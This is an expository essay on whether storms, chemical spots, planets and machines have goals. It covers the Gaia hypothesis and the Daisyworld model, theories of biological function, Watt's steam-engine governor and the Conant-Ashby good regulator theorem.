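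*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) separates four properties that other accounts often combine. An autonomous system rebuilds the structures that make it work. A goal-directed system tends to maintain whatever keeps it viable. An agent also adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen. An open-ended system can change what it measures, what it can do and what counts as success. The paper doesn't treat these as steps that evolution had to take in order.

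They say that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurring behaviour, but that what matters is where the norms come from. A thermostat's norms come from its users, while a cell's come from its own organisation. They count *Defining Agency* among the theories that equate agency with steady self-correction, and object that persistence and return to an attractor are too easy to achieve. This is somewhat unfair to *Defining Agency*, which also requires the norm to come from within the system.

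Under López-Díaz and Gershenson's stricter condition, a fully autonomous system makes and maintains all the parts that channel its processes. An enzyme is one such part. It speeds up a reaction without being used up, but it eventually wears out and other processes in the cell have to replace it. Because these parts wear out at different rates, the system must keep replacing them in time, so whether it maintains itself depends on more than its state at a single moment.

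A hurricane does some of this. Its eyewall and low pressure guide the flow of air, and the flow renews them. But much of what shapes the storm, such as the sea surface and the planet's rotation, would be there without it. *E. coli* depends on its surroundings too, but it builds the enzymes, membrane and flagella that let it use them. It also meets the condition of anticipation in a modest way. A rising nutrient concentration usually means more food ahead, and the cell can use its record of recent concentrations to adjust what it does next without needing to picture the food.

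### Close relatives of life

Some people see little point in distinguishing storms from organisms. Part of the case for grouping them comes from the mathematics of stability, which Keller traces to the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. Few American researchers knew this work until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, after which the US government and others paid for translations on a large scale. Engineers wanted it because it helped them guarantee that a machine's output would stay within bounds. Researchers then used similar methods to study many kinds of stable patterns, and the physicist Ilya Prigogine did much to promote the idea that such patterns explain order in living things as well as in heated fluids. Keller describes his role as part science, part synthesis and part promotion.

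A shared mathematics of stability doesn't show that storms or organisms have goals. McGregor and Virgo, who helped prove that nearly any behaviour fits some invented goal, argue more directly for grouping storms with organisms. They point out that lifeless systems driven by an outside source of energy can do many of the things people associate with life. They therefore doubt that there is a sharp boundary between living and lifeless systems, and suggest studying hurricanes and other examples of "near-life" with the methods biologists use for organisms.

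A biologist could ask what a hurricane feeds on, how it grows and what kills it, and get good answers. Strong hurricanes often even go through a process that resembles self-repair. A second ring of cloud forms outside the eyewall and cuts off its supply of moist air. The inner ring collapses, and the outer one contracts and takes its place. The storm weakens for a while and may then recover. This differs from replacing a worn-out part in that the new ring causes the old one to fail.

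McGregor and Virgo also give the example of a photocopier. When it breaks down, the people who rely on it call an engineer, so making copies indirectly helps keep the machine working. But it would be odd to say that it makes copies in order to get repaired. Defenders of Barandiaran and colleagues' definition can say that a photocopier's parts, unlike a cell's, don't depend on one another to avoid decay, since a sheet of glass stays intact without the rest of the machine. They have more difficulty with chemical spots, which produce themselves and move.

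In one well-known model of such spots, chemical A is the food and chemical B makes more of itself from it. When one molecule of A meets two of B, the result is three of B. If a and b are the concentrations at some point in a dish, then

∂a/∂t = D₁∇²a − ab² + r(1 − a)

∂b/∂t = D₂∇²b + ab² − kb

The terms with ∇² describe how each chemical spreads. The term ab² is the rate at which B converts A into more B. Fresh food arrives at the rate r(1 − a), and B decays at the rate kb.

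If r and k have suitable values, B gathers into separate spots instead of filling the dish or dying out. In the middle of a spot, B makes more of itself as fast as it decays or spreads away. Around the spot, A is scarce because the spot has used it up, and this keeps B from growing outwards indefinitely. A spot recovers from small disturbances but disappears if something dilutes it too much. It can also grow and divide. If there is more food on one side, B grows faster there and dies back on the other, so the spot can shift towards the food.

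Chemists have also made oil droplets that swim. The oil reacts with alkaline water to make a kind of soap, which lowers the surface tension unevenly and sets up a flow that pushes the droplet along. The reaction makes the water behind the droplet less alkaline, so the droplet tends to move towards fresh solution. This keeps the reaction going, but the reaction uses up the oil, and the droplet cannot make more.

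These examples complicate the contrast between hurricanes and bacteria. A droplet moves towards the conditions that keep it moving but doesn't rebuild itself, while a hurricane renews its own structure but can't turn towards warm water. A chemical spot both renews itself and moves towards the conditions that sustain it, without any separate part for sensing or steering. Barandiaran and colleagues want regulation to involve the whole system, so a moving spot seems to satisfy their definition at least as well as a bacterium following fucose. They can accept this, because they never claimed that agents must be alive, but they would then be attributing agency to something because one side of it grew faster than the other.

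López-Díaz and Gershenson could exclude the spot by requiring anticipation. The spot responds to differences in space as they arise, and has no record of the past to compare with the present, as *E. coli* has in its methyl groups. This physical difference is definite, but it is less clear that it marks the beginning of goals, since a larger organism could sense food at both ends of its body and turn towards the richer side without a memory.

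### Does needing something create a norm?

The accounts that connect goals with self-maintenance also assume that these goals are the system's own. Barandiaran and colleagues say that because an organism's existence is precarious, there is always something it "ought to do", for its own continuation and not just for an observer. They quote Jonas, who held that "to be" is an intrinsic goal of metabolism.

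A bacterium dies without food, and a flame goes out without oxygen. If the first fact implies that the bacterium ought to find food, the second seems to imply that the flame ought to find oxygen. If neither fact implies an "ought", then we can learn from a system's self-maintenance what it needs to continue, but not that it should continue. Similarly, a mechanic can say what a car needs to rust faster without suggesting that rusting is good for it.

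Barandiaran and Rama base norms more specifically on what the parts of an organism require of one another. The rest of the body needs the heart to pump blood at a certain rate, so a heart that beats too slowly is failing by a standard that comes from the body, not from a doctor. This explains how a part can fail while the organism is still alive. But a hurricane's low pressure also depends on the eyewall releasing heat at a certain rate. This kind of dependence is therefore not enough to create norms, unless a weak eyewall counts as faulty.

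They could add that failure is possible only where something compensates for it. When the heart beats too slowly, other parts of the body act to speed it up or to keep more blood flowing to the brain. No part of a hurricane responds to a weak eyewall by strengthening it. This requirement would exclude hurricanes and flames but keep ordinary organisms. However, a house with a thermostat compensates for cold, so the requirement has to be combined with self-maintenance. The two together may still admit the chemical spots.

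Survival is also a poor guide to what many organisms do. Most Pacific salmon die soon after they spawn. If their basic goal were to maintain themselves, the journey upstream would be a mistake. A defender could say that the goal is to maintain the species or the family line, but then the norm no longer comes from the existence of the fish that makes the journey. Barandiaran and Rama's main rivals avoid this problem by defining a trait's function as whatever natural selection favoured it for in the past.

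## Daisyworld and the Gaia hypothesis: can a planet regulate itself without a purpose?

The Earth's air contains both oxygen and methane because living things keep producing them. Without new supplies, reactions set off by sunlight between the two gases would remove the methane within about a decade. The chemist James Lovelock noticed this while working on how to detect life on other planets, and he came to see the atmosphere as part of life rather than its surroundings. He and the biologist Lynn Margulis developed this idea into the Gaia hypothesis.

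Lovelock and Margulis (1974), in *Atmospheric homeostasis by and for the biosphere*, proposed that living things together form an "active adaptive control system" that keeps the planet suitable for life. They thought that the Sun had brightened by at least 30 per cent since life began, yet the rocks seemed to show that the oceans had never frozen or boiled. They argued that either chance had kept conditions favourable for over three billion years or life had taken control. They also thought that something had to sense a harmful trend and act against it, much as an oven's sensor and controller do. A mechanism that just happened to oppose the trend would not, in their view, be enough.

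They called the atmosphere a contrivance and asked what each gas was for, as a physiologist might ask about fibrinogen, a protein that helps blood to clot. Making methane uses up to 5 per cent of the energy that photosynthesis captures. They reasoned that living things rarely waste so much energy, so methane must have an important purpose. They suggested that it carries hydrogen to the upper atmosphere, where the hydrogen can escape into space and leave more oxygen behind. They also thought that ammonia from living things keeps rain from becoming too acidic.

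### Foresight or rival planets

The molecular biologist W. Ford Doolittle objected in 1981 that organisms could not look after a planet in this way without foresight or planning. Natural selection explains how a heart can serve an animal without having been planned, but Richard Dawkins argued in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982) that it could not explain Gaia. For selection to produce Gaia, there would have to be many planets with life, most of which had died because their regulation failed, and the successful ones would have to produce copies of themselves. Selection within one planet seemed to work against Gaia, because if plants made oxygen for everyone's benefit, a plant that didn't use its resources to make oxygen would leave more offspring.

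Lovelock later insisted that neither he nor Margulis had ever proposed a teleological hypothesis. That is hard to reconcile with their statement that the atmosphere seems to exist for "a set of purposes", although Lovelock (1989) conceded that the early wording was sometimes more poetic than scientific. His main reply was the Daisyworld model, which he invented to show that a planet could regulate itself without foresight, according to a review of 25 years of research on it (Wood, Ackland and colleagues, *Daisyworld*, 2008).

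### Black and white daisies

Daisyworld is an imaginary planet with no clouds, almost no greenhouse effect and only two kinds of plant. Watson and Lovelock (1983), in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment*, gave white daisies an albedo of 0.75, meaning that they reflect 75 per cent of the sunlight. Bare ground has an albedo of 0.5 and black daisies 0.25. If W and B are the fractions of the planet that the white and black daisies cover, and x is the fraction of bare ground, then

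dW/dt = W(xβ₁ − 0.3)

dB/dt = B(xβ₂ − 0.3)

The number 0.3 is the death rate. β₁ and β₂ are the growth rates of the white and black daisies, and each depends on the temperature T where those daisies grow:

β = 1 − 0.003265(22.5 − T)²

Growth is fastest at 22.5 °C and stops at 5 °C and 40 °C. The planet as a whole has albedo A = 0.75W + 0.5x + 0.25B, and its temperature Tₚ balances the sunlight it absorbs against the heat it radiates:

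σ(Tₚ + 273)⁴ = 917L(1 − A)

Here σ is the physical constant that relates temperature to radiation, and L is the brightness of the sun, with 1 as a standard value. Finally, daisies with albedo a have the local temperature

T = Tₚ + 20(A − a)

so black daisies are always warmer than white ones, by 20 × (0.75 − 0.25), or 10 degrees.

When the cover of both kinds is steady, both must be growing at the same rate. Since they can't be at the same temperature, they must be equally far from 22.5 °C on opposite sides. The white daisies are therefore at 17.5 °C and the black ones at 27.5 °C, however bright the sun is. Working through the equations for a 10 per cent rise in sunlight gives these values:

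| | Before (L = 1) | Just after the rise (L = 1.1) | Once the daisies settle (L = 1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet's temperature (°C) | 21.8 | 29.0 | 20.9 |
| White daisies' temperature (°C) | 17.5 | 24.6 | 17.5 |
| Black daisies' temperature (°C) | 27.5 | 34.6 | 27.5 |
| White growth rate | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Black growth rate | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| White cover | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Black cover | 27% | 27% | 18% |

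The extra sunlight first warms everything by about 7 degrees. This takes the black daisies far above their best temperature, so they die faster than they grow. The white daisies are now closer to their best temperature, so they spread. The planet reflects more light and cools until both kinds return to their original temperatures. It ends up almost a degree cooler than before the sun brightened, because the cooler white daisies now cover more of it.

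Black and white daisies can live together while L is between about 0.75 and 1.38. Over that range, a lifeless planet would warm from about 6 °C to 52 °C, while Daisyworld cools from about 26 °C to 19 °C. Above that range, the black daisies are gone and the white ones have little room left to spread. The planet then warms about as fast as a lifeless one, though it stays about 30 °C cooler. By these equations, the white daisies die out when L reaches about 1.56, and the temperature jumps from about 31 °C to 62 °C.

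Dimming the sun slightly wouldn't bring the daisies back, because the bare planet would still be too hot for a few seeds to grow. L would have to fall to about 1.22. Between 1.22 and 1.56 the planet has two attractors, one with daisies and one without, and its state depends on its history, which is called hysteresis. *The Circular Logic of Gaia* (2015) defines Gaian regulation in terms of fragile hysteresis loops.

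### What the model assumes

Daisyworld shows that living things can regulate a planet's temperature without a planner. Each daisy only grows or dies according to the conditions around it, and none senses the planet's temperature. Watson and Lovelock stressed that the system contains "no physically real reference temperature". Weber and Robinson, in *Daisyworld homeostasis and the earth system*, nevertheless call the daisies' best temperature a set point. That temperature, 22.5°C, is a property of the daisies, but no part of a daisy compares it with anything. It is therefore more like the height of a lake's outlet, which limits the water level, than the temperature setting on an oven.

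The result depends on several assumptions, most importantly that a daisy changes its own temperature in the same direction as the planet's. White daisies spread on a hot planet because being white cools them, and they cool the planet as a side effect. Wood and colleagues acknowledge that this match between local and global effects is a special case and not very common in the real world. A microbe that releases a greenhouse gas, for example, warms its competitors as much as itself, so the warming gives it no advantage over them.

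The model also requires heat to spread imperfectly between the patches of daisies. If heat spread perfectly, all the daisies would have the same temperature and colour would make no difference to their growth. If it didn't spread at all, the two kinds could not regulate the temperature together.

Watson and Lovelock tested the first assumption by adding white clouds that form over black daisies. Black daisies were still warmer than white ones, but both now cooled the planet. The white daisies died out, and the black ones kept the temperature fairly steady, though below their optimum. Watson and Lovelock concluded that the essential feature was the peak in the growth curve. Whether life warms or cools the planet, the temperature eventually reaches a point where further growth would make conditions worse for growth. This explains why there is a limit, but the limit needn't be anywhere near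 the daisies' optimum.

Dawkins's objection about cheats damaged this model less than one might expect. Lovelock added grey daisies that grew slightly faster because they made no pigment. They flourished when the temperature was ideal and declined when it wasn't, so regulation continued. The white and black daisies benefited directly from their pigment, so they weren't making a sacrifice for others.

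### Two reins

Inman Harvey, a researcher in artificial life, used a simpler version of Daisyworld to explain its regulation through rein control, an idea from physiology. A rein can pull a horse's head one way but can't push it the other, so a rider needs two. Similarly, a heater can keep a room at 22.5 °C only if it is always colder outside. White daisies can only cool the planet and black ones can only warm it, so together they can oppose disturbances in both directions.

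Harvey put the black and white daisies in separate beds with some heat passing between them. As a bed warms, the share of it covered by daisies rises in a straight line to a peak at the best temperature, then falls in a straight line. On the cool side of the peak, warming produces more white daisies, which reflect more light and oppose the warming. On the hot side, warming kills white daisies and the ground absorbs more light, so the feedback is positive. The white bed therefore settles on the cool side and the black bed on the hot side. If the sun becomes strong enough to push the white bed over the peak, the daisies collapse. With Watson and Lovelock's rounded growth curve, they survive until the bed is about 7 degrees past the peak, because growth falls slowly at first.

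In *Hysteresis and the Limits of Homeostasis*, Dyke and Harvey (2005) found that, surprisingly, hardier daisies, which tolerate a wider range of temperatures, can make a system less able to withstand disturbances. Wood and colleagues explain that near the limits of regulation, hardier daisies of the wrong colour survive for longer and keep pushing the temperature in the wrong direction.

### Daisies that adapt

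The original daisies can't evolve to prefer a different temperature, as real organisms might. In one variant, a plant called kudzu is the same colour as the black daisies but grows best at 33 °C. It replaces the black daisies because it does better on warm ground, and then keeps warming the planet after they would have declined. The white daisies die earlier than they otherwise would, and the kudzu eventually dies too.

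In 1998, Robertson and Robinson let each kind's preferred temperature drift towards the temperature it was experiencing. Even slow adaptation weakened the regulation. As the sun brightened, the black daisies adapted to the heat instead of giving way to the white ones. Lenton and Lovelock replied that in this model life could flourish near absolute zero, which is absurd. They added a second factor to the growth rate:

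β = [1 − k(T − T₁)²][1 − k′(T₁ − T₂)²]

T₁ is the temperature the daisies currently prefer, and T₂ is the temperature at which the chemistry of life works best. The constants k and k′ set how steeply growth falls with distance from each. Daisies can still adapt, but they grow more slowly the further their preference is from T₂. This penalty restored some regulation.

In another model, by Williams and Noble, whether the daisies regulated the planet depended on how quickly their colours and preferred temperatures evolved. They didn't regulate it if preferred temperatures changed much faster than colours, but they did if colours changed faster. If colours changed faster still, the daisies held the planet near one temperature until the sun became too strong and they collapsed. New daisies then held it at a higher temperature.

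Adaptation can help life even when it is bad for regulation. Lenton and Lovelock (2001) found that organisms that adapt to prevailing conditions can survive over a wider range of sunlight. A planet could therefore stay inhabited for billions of years without any regulation, because life kept adapting to it. This means the persistence of life on Earth is, on its own, rather weak evidence for Gaia.

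### What a thing was selected for

Researchers have also used rein control to describe how the body regulates blood sugar, which insulin lowers and glucagon raises. Most biologists would say that these hormones are there to control blood sugar, but it sounds odd to say that black daisies are there to control Daisyworld's temperature. The pattern of control is so similar in the two cases that something else must explain the difference.

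On selected-effect accounts, a thing's function depends on its history. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is an effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Pumping is their function because it explains why animals have hearts, while the noise is a by-product.

Wright's formula counts some strange things as functions. The philosopher Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist who notices a leak in a gas hose but is knocked out by the gas before he can fix it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, but releasing gas is surely not its function. The same is true of a hurricane, where the low pressure at the centre is there partly because it draws in moist air.

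Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), and Karen Neander, in a 1991 paper, gave accounts that avoid this problem by requiring a history of copying and selection. For Neander, a trait's function is whatever earlier copies of the trait did that caused natural selection to favour them. This also explains how a trait can fail to perform its function. A malformed heart that can't pump is still supposed to pump, because that is what ancestral hearts did to help their owners survive and reproduce.

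On this account the weather has no purposes. A storm's low pressure was not inherited from earlier storms that drew in more air than their rivals and so left more descendants. Even when the remains of one hurricane start another, the new storm doesn't inherit the features that made the first one successful. Nor do mid-latitude storms exist now because some earlier storms were better than others at carrying heat towards the poles.

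On this account, if Daisyworld's white daisies evolved because their pigment cooled them, the pigment's function is to cool the flower. Cooling the planet is a by-product, like the thumping of the heart. So the planet regulates its temperature and parts of the system have purposes, but regulating the temperature isn't one of those purposes. Similarly, microbes release the Earth's methane as waste from a chemical reaction that gives them energy. They weren't selected for the gas's effect on hydrogen in the upper atmosphere, so that effect isn't methane's function.

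A common objection to selected-effect accounts is that they make purpose depend too much on the past. If lightning struck a swamp and by chance assembled an exact copy of a living person, the copy's heart would have no function on these accounts, even though it would pump just as well. Those who find this unacceptable may prefer an account based on how a system maintains itself now. But defenders of selected effects can accept the result, because they are trying to explain what a thing is for rather than what it can do.

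### Can planets be selected?

Doolittle later became more sympathetic to Gaia. In 2014 he argued that natural selection might work through survival alone, without reproduction. Suppose that 1,000 planets have life, and by chance half of them have feedbacks that stabilise the climate. Every 500 million years, each stable planet has a 10 per cent chance of losing all life, and each of the others has a 50 per cent chance. After three billion years, about 266 of the stable planets and 8 of the others are still inhabited. The share of inhabited planets with stabilising feedbacks has risen from 50 to 97 per cent, although no planet has reproduced.

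This answers Dawkins's claim that planets would have to reproduce, but it explains less than ordinary selection does. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated the difference with a classroom that admits only children who can read. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room can read, but not how any of the children learned. Similarly, survival explains why most inhabited planets are stable, but not how a given planet came to have its feedbacks.

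Neander replied to Sober that selection among organisms also makes complex adaptations more likely to appear, because when a useful trait spreads, there are more individuals in which a further improvement can arise. Selection by survival doesn't have this effect, because the number of planets only falls. Doolittle pointed out that planets that last longer have more time to acquire further stabilising features. But they also have more time to acquire harmful ones, and nothing makes the next change more likely to be helpful.

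If survival alone were enough to give something a purpose, purposes would also be very common. The pebbles left on an old beach are mostly hard, because the sea has worn the soft ones away, but it would be strange to conclude that their hardness is for resisting the sea.

In *Selection for Gaia across multiple scales* (2018), Lenton and colleagues described a process called sequential selection, which could work on a single planet. If life destabilises its surroundings, it may nearly die out and then recover in a different arrangement. If that arrangement is also unstable, the same thing happens again. Stable arrangements last longer, so the planet will spend most of its time in one. This explains well why an observer would probably find the planet in a stable state, but it isn't evidence that the planet has a purpose, since a ball in a shaken tray also ends up in a deep hollow more often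 than a shallow one.

The case that regulation has a purpose may be stronger when it evolves through selection among units smaller than a planet. In a thesis on self-regulating systems, Williams modelled microbial communities in connected flasks. The communities evolved to regulate their surroundings through selection at more than one level, even without Daisyworld's special assumptions. But if those communities were selected because each improved its own flask, the purpose of the regulation is to improve the flask. It would have a planetary purpose only if effects on the whole planet had contributed to the selection.

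Doolittle and Inkpen suggested in 2018 that natural selection might act on a process such as the nitrogen cycle. They compared it to a song that survives because new singers keep learning it. Different microbes have carried out the cycle's steps at different times, and new species can make a living by taking part. The cycle therefore resembles something that is copied more closely than a planet does. But it could have been selected for regulating the Earth only if rival versions had regulated the Earth less well and disappeared for that reason.

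### Has the Earth been regulated?

All this would matter less for the Earth if its conditions had never been regulated. Latour and Lenton, who are sympathetic to Gaia, acknowledge in *Extending the Domain of Freedom* that the idea of a self-regulating Earth is still highly controversial. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as successful regulation. In 1974, Lovelock and Margulis claimed that conditions had always been those most favourable to life, but by 1989 Lovelock claimed only that they had remained tolerable.

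The oceanographer Toby Tyrrell examined the evidence in his book *On Gaia* (2013) and rejected the hypothesis. He argued that the Earth has often been poorly suited to life. Ice sheets covered large areas of productive land during the ice ages, and much earlier the planet had largely frozen over. Most of the air is nitrogen, yet plants and plankton often run short of nitrogen in a form they can use. Organisms seem well suited to their surroundings mainly because they evolved to fit them. Tyrrell accepted that life has changed the planet profoundly, but concluded that the two influence each other with no general tendency to improve conditions for life.

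Later reconstructions of past temperatures also count against the original claim. In 2024, Judd and colleagues estimated that Earth's average surface temperature has ranged between 11 °C and 36 °C over the past 485 million years. Complex life survived throughout, but the temperature varied far more than on Daisyworld, where it stays nearly constant.

A variable temperature could still be regulated on some timescales. In 2022, Arnscheidt and Rothman looked for evidence of such regulation in records covering the past 66 million years. If a temperature varies at random with nothing to restore it, its typical change grows with the square root of time, so the change doubles over a period four times as long. A stabilising feedback makes the growth level off. Arnscheidt and Rothman found evidence of stabilising feedbacks on timescales of about 4,000 to 400,000 years, but not on longer ones.

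The upper end of that range fits the time rock weathering takes to restore the balance of carbon dioxide. But weathering would work on a lifeless planet too, so evidence of regulation isn't automatically evidence of Gaia. Lovelock and Margulis had considered only chance and active control by life as explanations. Watson and Lovelock suggested that life helps to remove carbon dioxide and does so faster when the planet is warmer, which would strengthen the feedback. The temperature record alone can't show how much of the effect is due to life.

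The lack of a visible feedback over millions of years suggests that luck may have contributed to the Earth's long habitability. In a 2020 simulation, Tyrrell gave 100,000 planets random climate feedbacks and ran each one 100 times with different random disturbances, to see whether it stayed habitable for three billion years. About 9 per cent succeeded at least once, but most of these succeeded in fewer than 10 of their 100 runs. Some feedbacks clearly improved a planet's chances without guaranteeing success. The simulated planets were highly simplified, so the exact percentages don't apply to real ones.

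Using the Earth as evidence is also a problem, because nobody could discuss the question on a planet where life had died out early. People would find that their planet had a long history of habitability even if such histories were extremely rare and due entirely to chance.

### A living or intelligent planet

De Castro and Lauer have recently made a stronger claim than Lovelock's later ones. In *The Gaia hypothesis revisited*, they argue that the Earth is literally a superorganism. They propose that physical systems tend towards structures that use more energy, that complex structures begin to coordinate their own parts, and that living things overcome limits to growth by combining into larger wholes. A lichen, for instance, forms when a fungus and a photosynthetic partner live together and exchange nutrients. De Castro and Lauer see Gaia as the largest such whole.

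The first step relies on the disputed idea that such systems maximise their use or dissipation of energy. The last step is also doubtful. Partners in a lichen benefit each other directly, and lichens that work well can spread at the expense of those that don't. Neither fact shows that all the species on a planet will form one organism. Organisms have often combined, so a planetary organism is conceivable, but researchers would still have to find coordination among the planet's species.

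Rubin, Veloz and Maldonado argued in 2021 that regulation is the wrong test of whether Gaia is alive. They followed a tradition that defines living things by self-production, and asked whether the Earth's chemistry produces everything it needs to keep going. They listed a simplified set of chemical reactions and searched it for groups that replace every substance they use up. They matched the groups they found to stages in the Earth's history.

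This is a clearer test than a comparison with organisms, but a network of reactions can replace what it uses without having a purpose, as the water cycle does. A cell makes the membrane and enzymes that hold its reactions together, whereas gravity holds the Earth's atmosphere in place and would do so without life. Enzymes inside organisms control much of the planet's chemistry, but that may show only that the planet contains many self-producing things.

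*Intelligence as a planetary scale process* (2022), by Adam Frank, David Grinspoon and Sara Walker, extends the idea of intelligence from individuals and groups to planets. They define planetary intelligence as collective knowledge that operates across a planet and becomes part of how its systems work. They distinguish four stages. In an immature biosphere, life has little effect on the planet. In a mature biosphere, life helps to keep the planet habitable. In an immature technosphere, such as the present Earth's, technology is powerful enough to change the planet, but the consequences are not controlled. In a mature technosphere, technology would help to sustain the planet.

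The later stages are easier to connect with intelligence in the ordinary sense. In the 1980s, for example, scientists discovered that certain industrial gases were destroying the ozone layer, and governments agreed to phase them out. It is less clear what is gained by attributing intelligence to the planet as well as to the people and institutions involved. For a biosphere without people, the argument depends on using "knowledge" broadly enough to cover information that organisms use to stay alive. Daisyworld shows that a biosphere could keep its planet habitable without any such collective knowledge, so habitability alone wouldn't be evidence of it.

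In *Beyond fatalism*, Merlo and Barandiaran (2024) defend the autonomy of life against the view that the purpose of life is to use up energy. One version of that view compares nature to a warm house in winter, where most of the heat escapes through a window if someone opens it. They reply that the heat doesn't open the window, and that people design houses to keep heat in. Organisms also store energy for later use. Merlo and Barandiaran conclude that living things, unlike simpler self-organised structures, can set their own goals.

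They then recommend treating the Earth as "an integrated autonomous entity". Drawing on work by the Earth scientist Axel Kleidon, they describe its best state as cool but not frozen, with little carbon dioxide in the air and a large store of chemical energy that living things can use. They call burning fossil fuels a malfunction because it moves the planet away from that state.

Merlo and Barandiaran's argument about organisms doesn't establish this claim about the planet. A malfunction requires a standard, and Barandiaran's earlier work requires that standard to come from within the system. Merlo and Barandiaran don't identify anything in the Earth that sets its goals, or show how it would meet the conditions for agency that Barandiaran helped to formulate. Kleidon's best state is the one in which the planet's processes do the most work, but a planet that does less work hasn't necessarily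 failed at anything. Merlo and Barandiaran seem to recognise part of the problem, since they write that thermodynamics alone isn't enough to define what it would mean to use energy better. They look for the answer in how life is organised across the planet. But Daisyworld's life is also organised across a whole planet, and its daisies keep the temperature steady even though neither the daisies nor the planet has that goal.

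## A steam-engine governor and Ashby's homeostat: does regulation require intelligence?

A governor keeps a steam engine running at a nearly steady speed even as the load and steam pressure change. James Watt adapted the device from windmills in 1788. A vertical spindle turns with the engine's flywheel and carries two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing out and up, and a linkage partly closes the valve that lets in steam. When the engine slows down, the balls sink and the valve opens.

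If θ is the angle between the arms and the vertical, then

θ″ = Ω² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′

where Ω is the rate at which the spindle turns, l is the length of the arms, g is the acceleration due to gravity and r depends on the friction in the hinges. The first term on the right is the outward effect of the spinning and the second is the effect of gravity. They balance when cos θ = g/(lΩ²). With arms half a metre long, the balls settle at 45 degrees when the spindle turns about 50 times a minute, and at 50 degrees when it turns about 53 times.

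A person could also regulate the engine by watching its speed and turning the valve by hand, which takes attention and some understanding of engines. The governor does the same job with two balls and some levers, so either regulation doesn't require intelligence or the governor has a little intelligence.

### Does the arm angle represent the speed?

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor to argue against the view that thinking must be computation. He imagined an engineer who solves Watt's problem with a program that measures the flywheel's speed and compares it with the desired speed. If they differ, the program measures the steam pressure, calculates how much the pressure should change, works out how far to move the valve, moves it and starts again. Such a device needs symbols for speed and pressure, and it follows the steps in order. The governor has no symbols or steps,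 because its arms and the engine change at the same time, each affecting how fast the other changes. Van Gelder thought that brains might work more like governors than like programs, though he didn't think that governors have minds.

The obvious objection is that the arm angle represents the engine's speed. Van Gelder replied that the equations explain everything the governor does without the idea of representation, and that the angle matches the speed only when the engine runs steadily. If the load suddenly drops, the engine speeds up before the arms rise, even though the governor is working normally.

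William Bechtel, another philosopher, defended the objection in 1998. He took a representation to be something that stands in for something else and is relied on by a user for that reason. The flywheel's speed affects the valve only through the angle of the arms, and the valve ends up in a suitable position because that angle stands in for the speed. The delay is not a serious problem for this view, since an out-of-date map still represents a town. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) suggests that people resist calling the angle a representation mainly because the parts of a governor push one another. If an electrical sensor measured the angle and sent a signal to a motor on the valve, the angle would seem much more like a representation, although its role would be the same.

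The climate's fastest feedback has nothing like the governor's arms, because the surface's temperature directly affects how much heat it radiates and no other quantity has to stand in for it. Carbon dioxide in the rock-weathering cycle comes closer, because its amount depends on past temperatures and affects later ones. But Watt included the arms to make the valve respond to the engine's speed, and carbon dioxide isn't in the air for any such purpose. Anyone who thinks the arms represent speed because of what Watt built them to do can therefore deny that carbon dioxide represents temperature.

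Researchers also disagree about whether the governor computes. Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2026), in *When does a control system compute?*, argue that it does, and that philosophers should therefore stop using it as a counterexample. In their view, a computer is a physical system that something uses to find the result of an abstract calculation, so not every physical process is a computation. The user need not be conscious or even alive, and in a control system they treat the regulated machine as the user. For the governor, the problem is how far to open the valve at a given speed. The spindle's motion encodes the problem, the arms move, and the valve's position gives the answer.

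Horsman and colleagues conclude that all control systems compute to some degree, so computing in this sense is no more a sign of intelligence than regulating is. Their account also assumes a controller separate from what it controls, and the weather doesn't divide this way.

### What Conant and Ashby proved

A famous theorem appears to show that every successful regulator needs some kind of internal picture of what it regulates. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model*, consider a system that can be in various states and a regulator that can make various responses. The state and the response together determine the outcome. The regulator is optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimising

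H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

where p(z) is the share of the time that outcome z occurs. H(Z) is the entropy of the outcomes, in bits. It is zero if the same outcome always occurs.

Suppose a gardener regulates the temperature of a greenhouse in three equally common kinds of weather. This table gives the temperature in °C for each of three responses:

| Weather | Heater on | Heater off, vents closed | Vents open |
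|---|---|---|---|
| Frosty | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Mild and cloudy | 35 | 20 | 20 |
| Mild and sunny | 45 | 30 | 20 |

If the gardener always leaves the heater off and the vents closed, the three outcomes are equally likely and the entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If she uses the heater on frosty days, does nothing on cloudy ones and opens the vents on sunny ones, the temperature is always 20 °C and the entropy is zero.

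According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator makes exactly one response to each state. In mathematical terms, there is a mapping from states to responses. The proof has two steps:

1. An optimal regulator can't mix responses that lead to different outcomes in the same state. If the gardener forgets the heater on one frosty day in ten, the greenhouse is at 5 °C on one day in thirty, and the entropy rises from zero to about 0.2 bits. Making the rarer outcome rarer still always reduces the entropy, so any such mixture could be improved.
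2. An optimal regulator can mix responses that lead to the same outcome. On cloudy days the gardener could toss a coin to decide whether to open the vents. Dropping one of the two responses leaves the entropy unchanged and makes the regulator simpler. Once she has done this for every state, there is one response to each.

The "model" in the title is just this list of pairings. It is like a set of instructions, and nobody could use it to predict tomorrow's weather or how hot a closed greenhouse would get. Different states can share a response, so the gardener could open the vents on both kinds of mild day. If one response were best in all weathers, always making that response would also count as a model.

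The title therefore claims more than the paper proves. The gardener who tosses a coin on cloudy days is a perfect regulator, but her behaviour isn't a mapping. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators aren't models, but call them "unnecessarily complex". They also recognise that adjusting the definition of a model could make "practically any assertion one likes" true. Yet they conclude that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to be a successful and efficient regulator. Most readers would take "models" here to mean something richer than a list of responses.

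The measure of success, low entropy, is also unusual. A greenhouse that was always at 45 °C would count as perfectly regulated because its temperature would have zero entropy, even though the plants would die.

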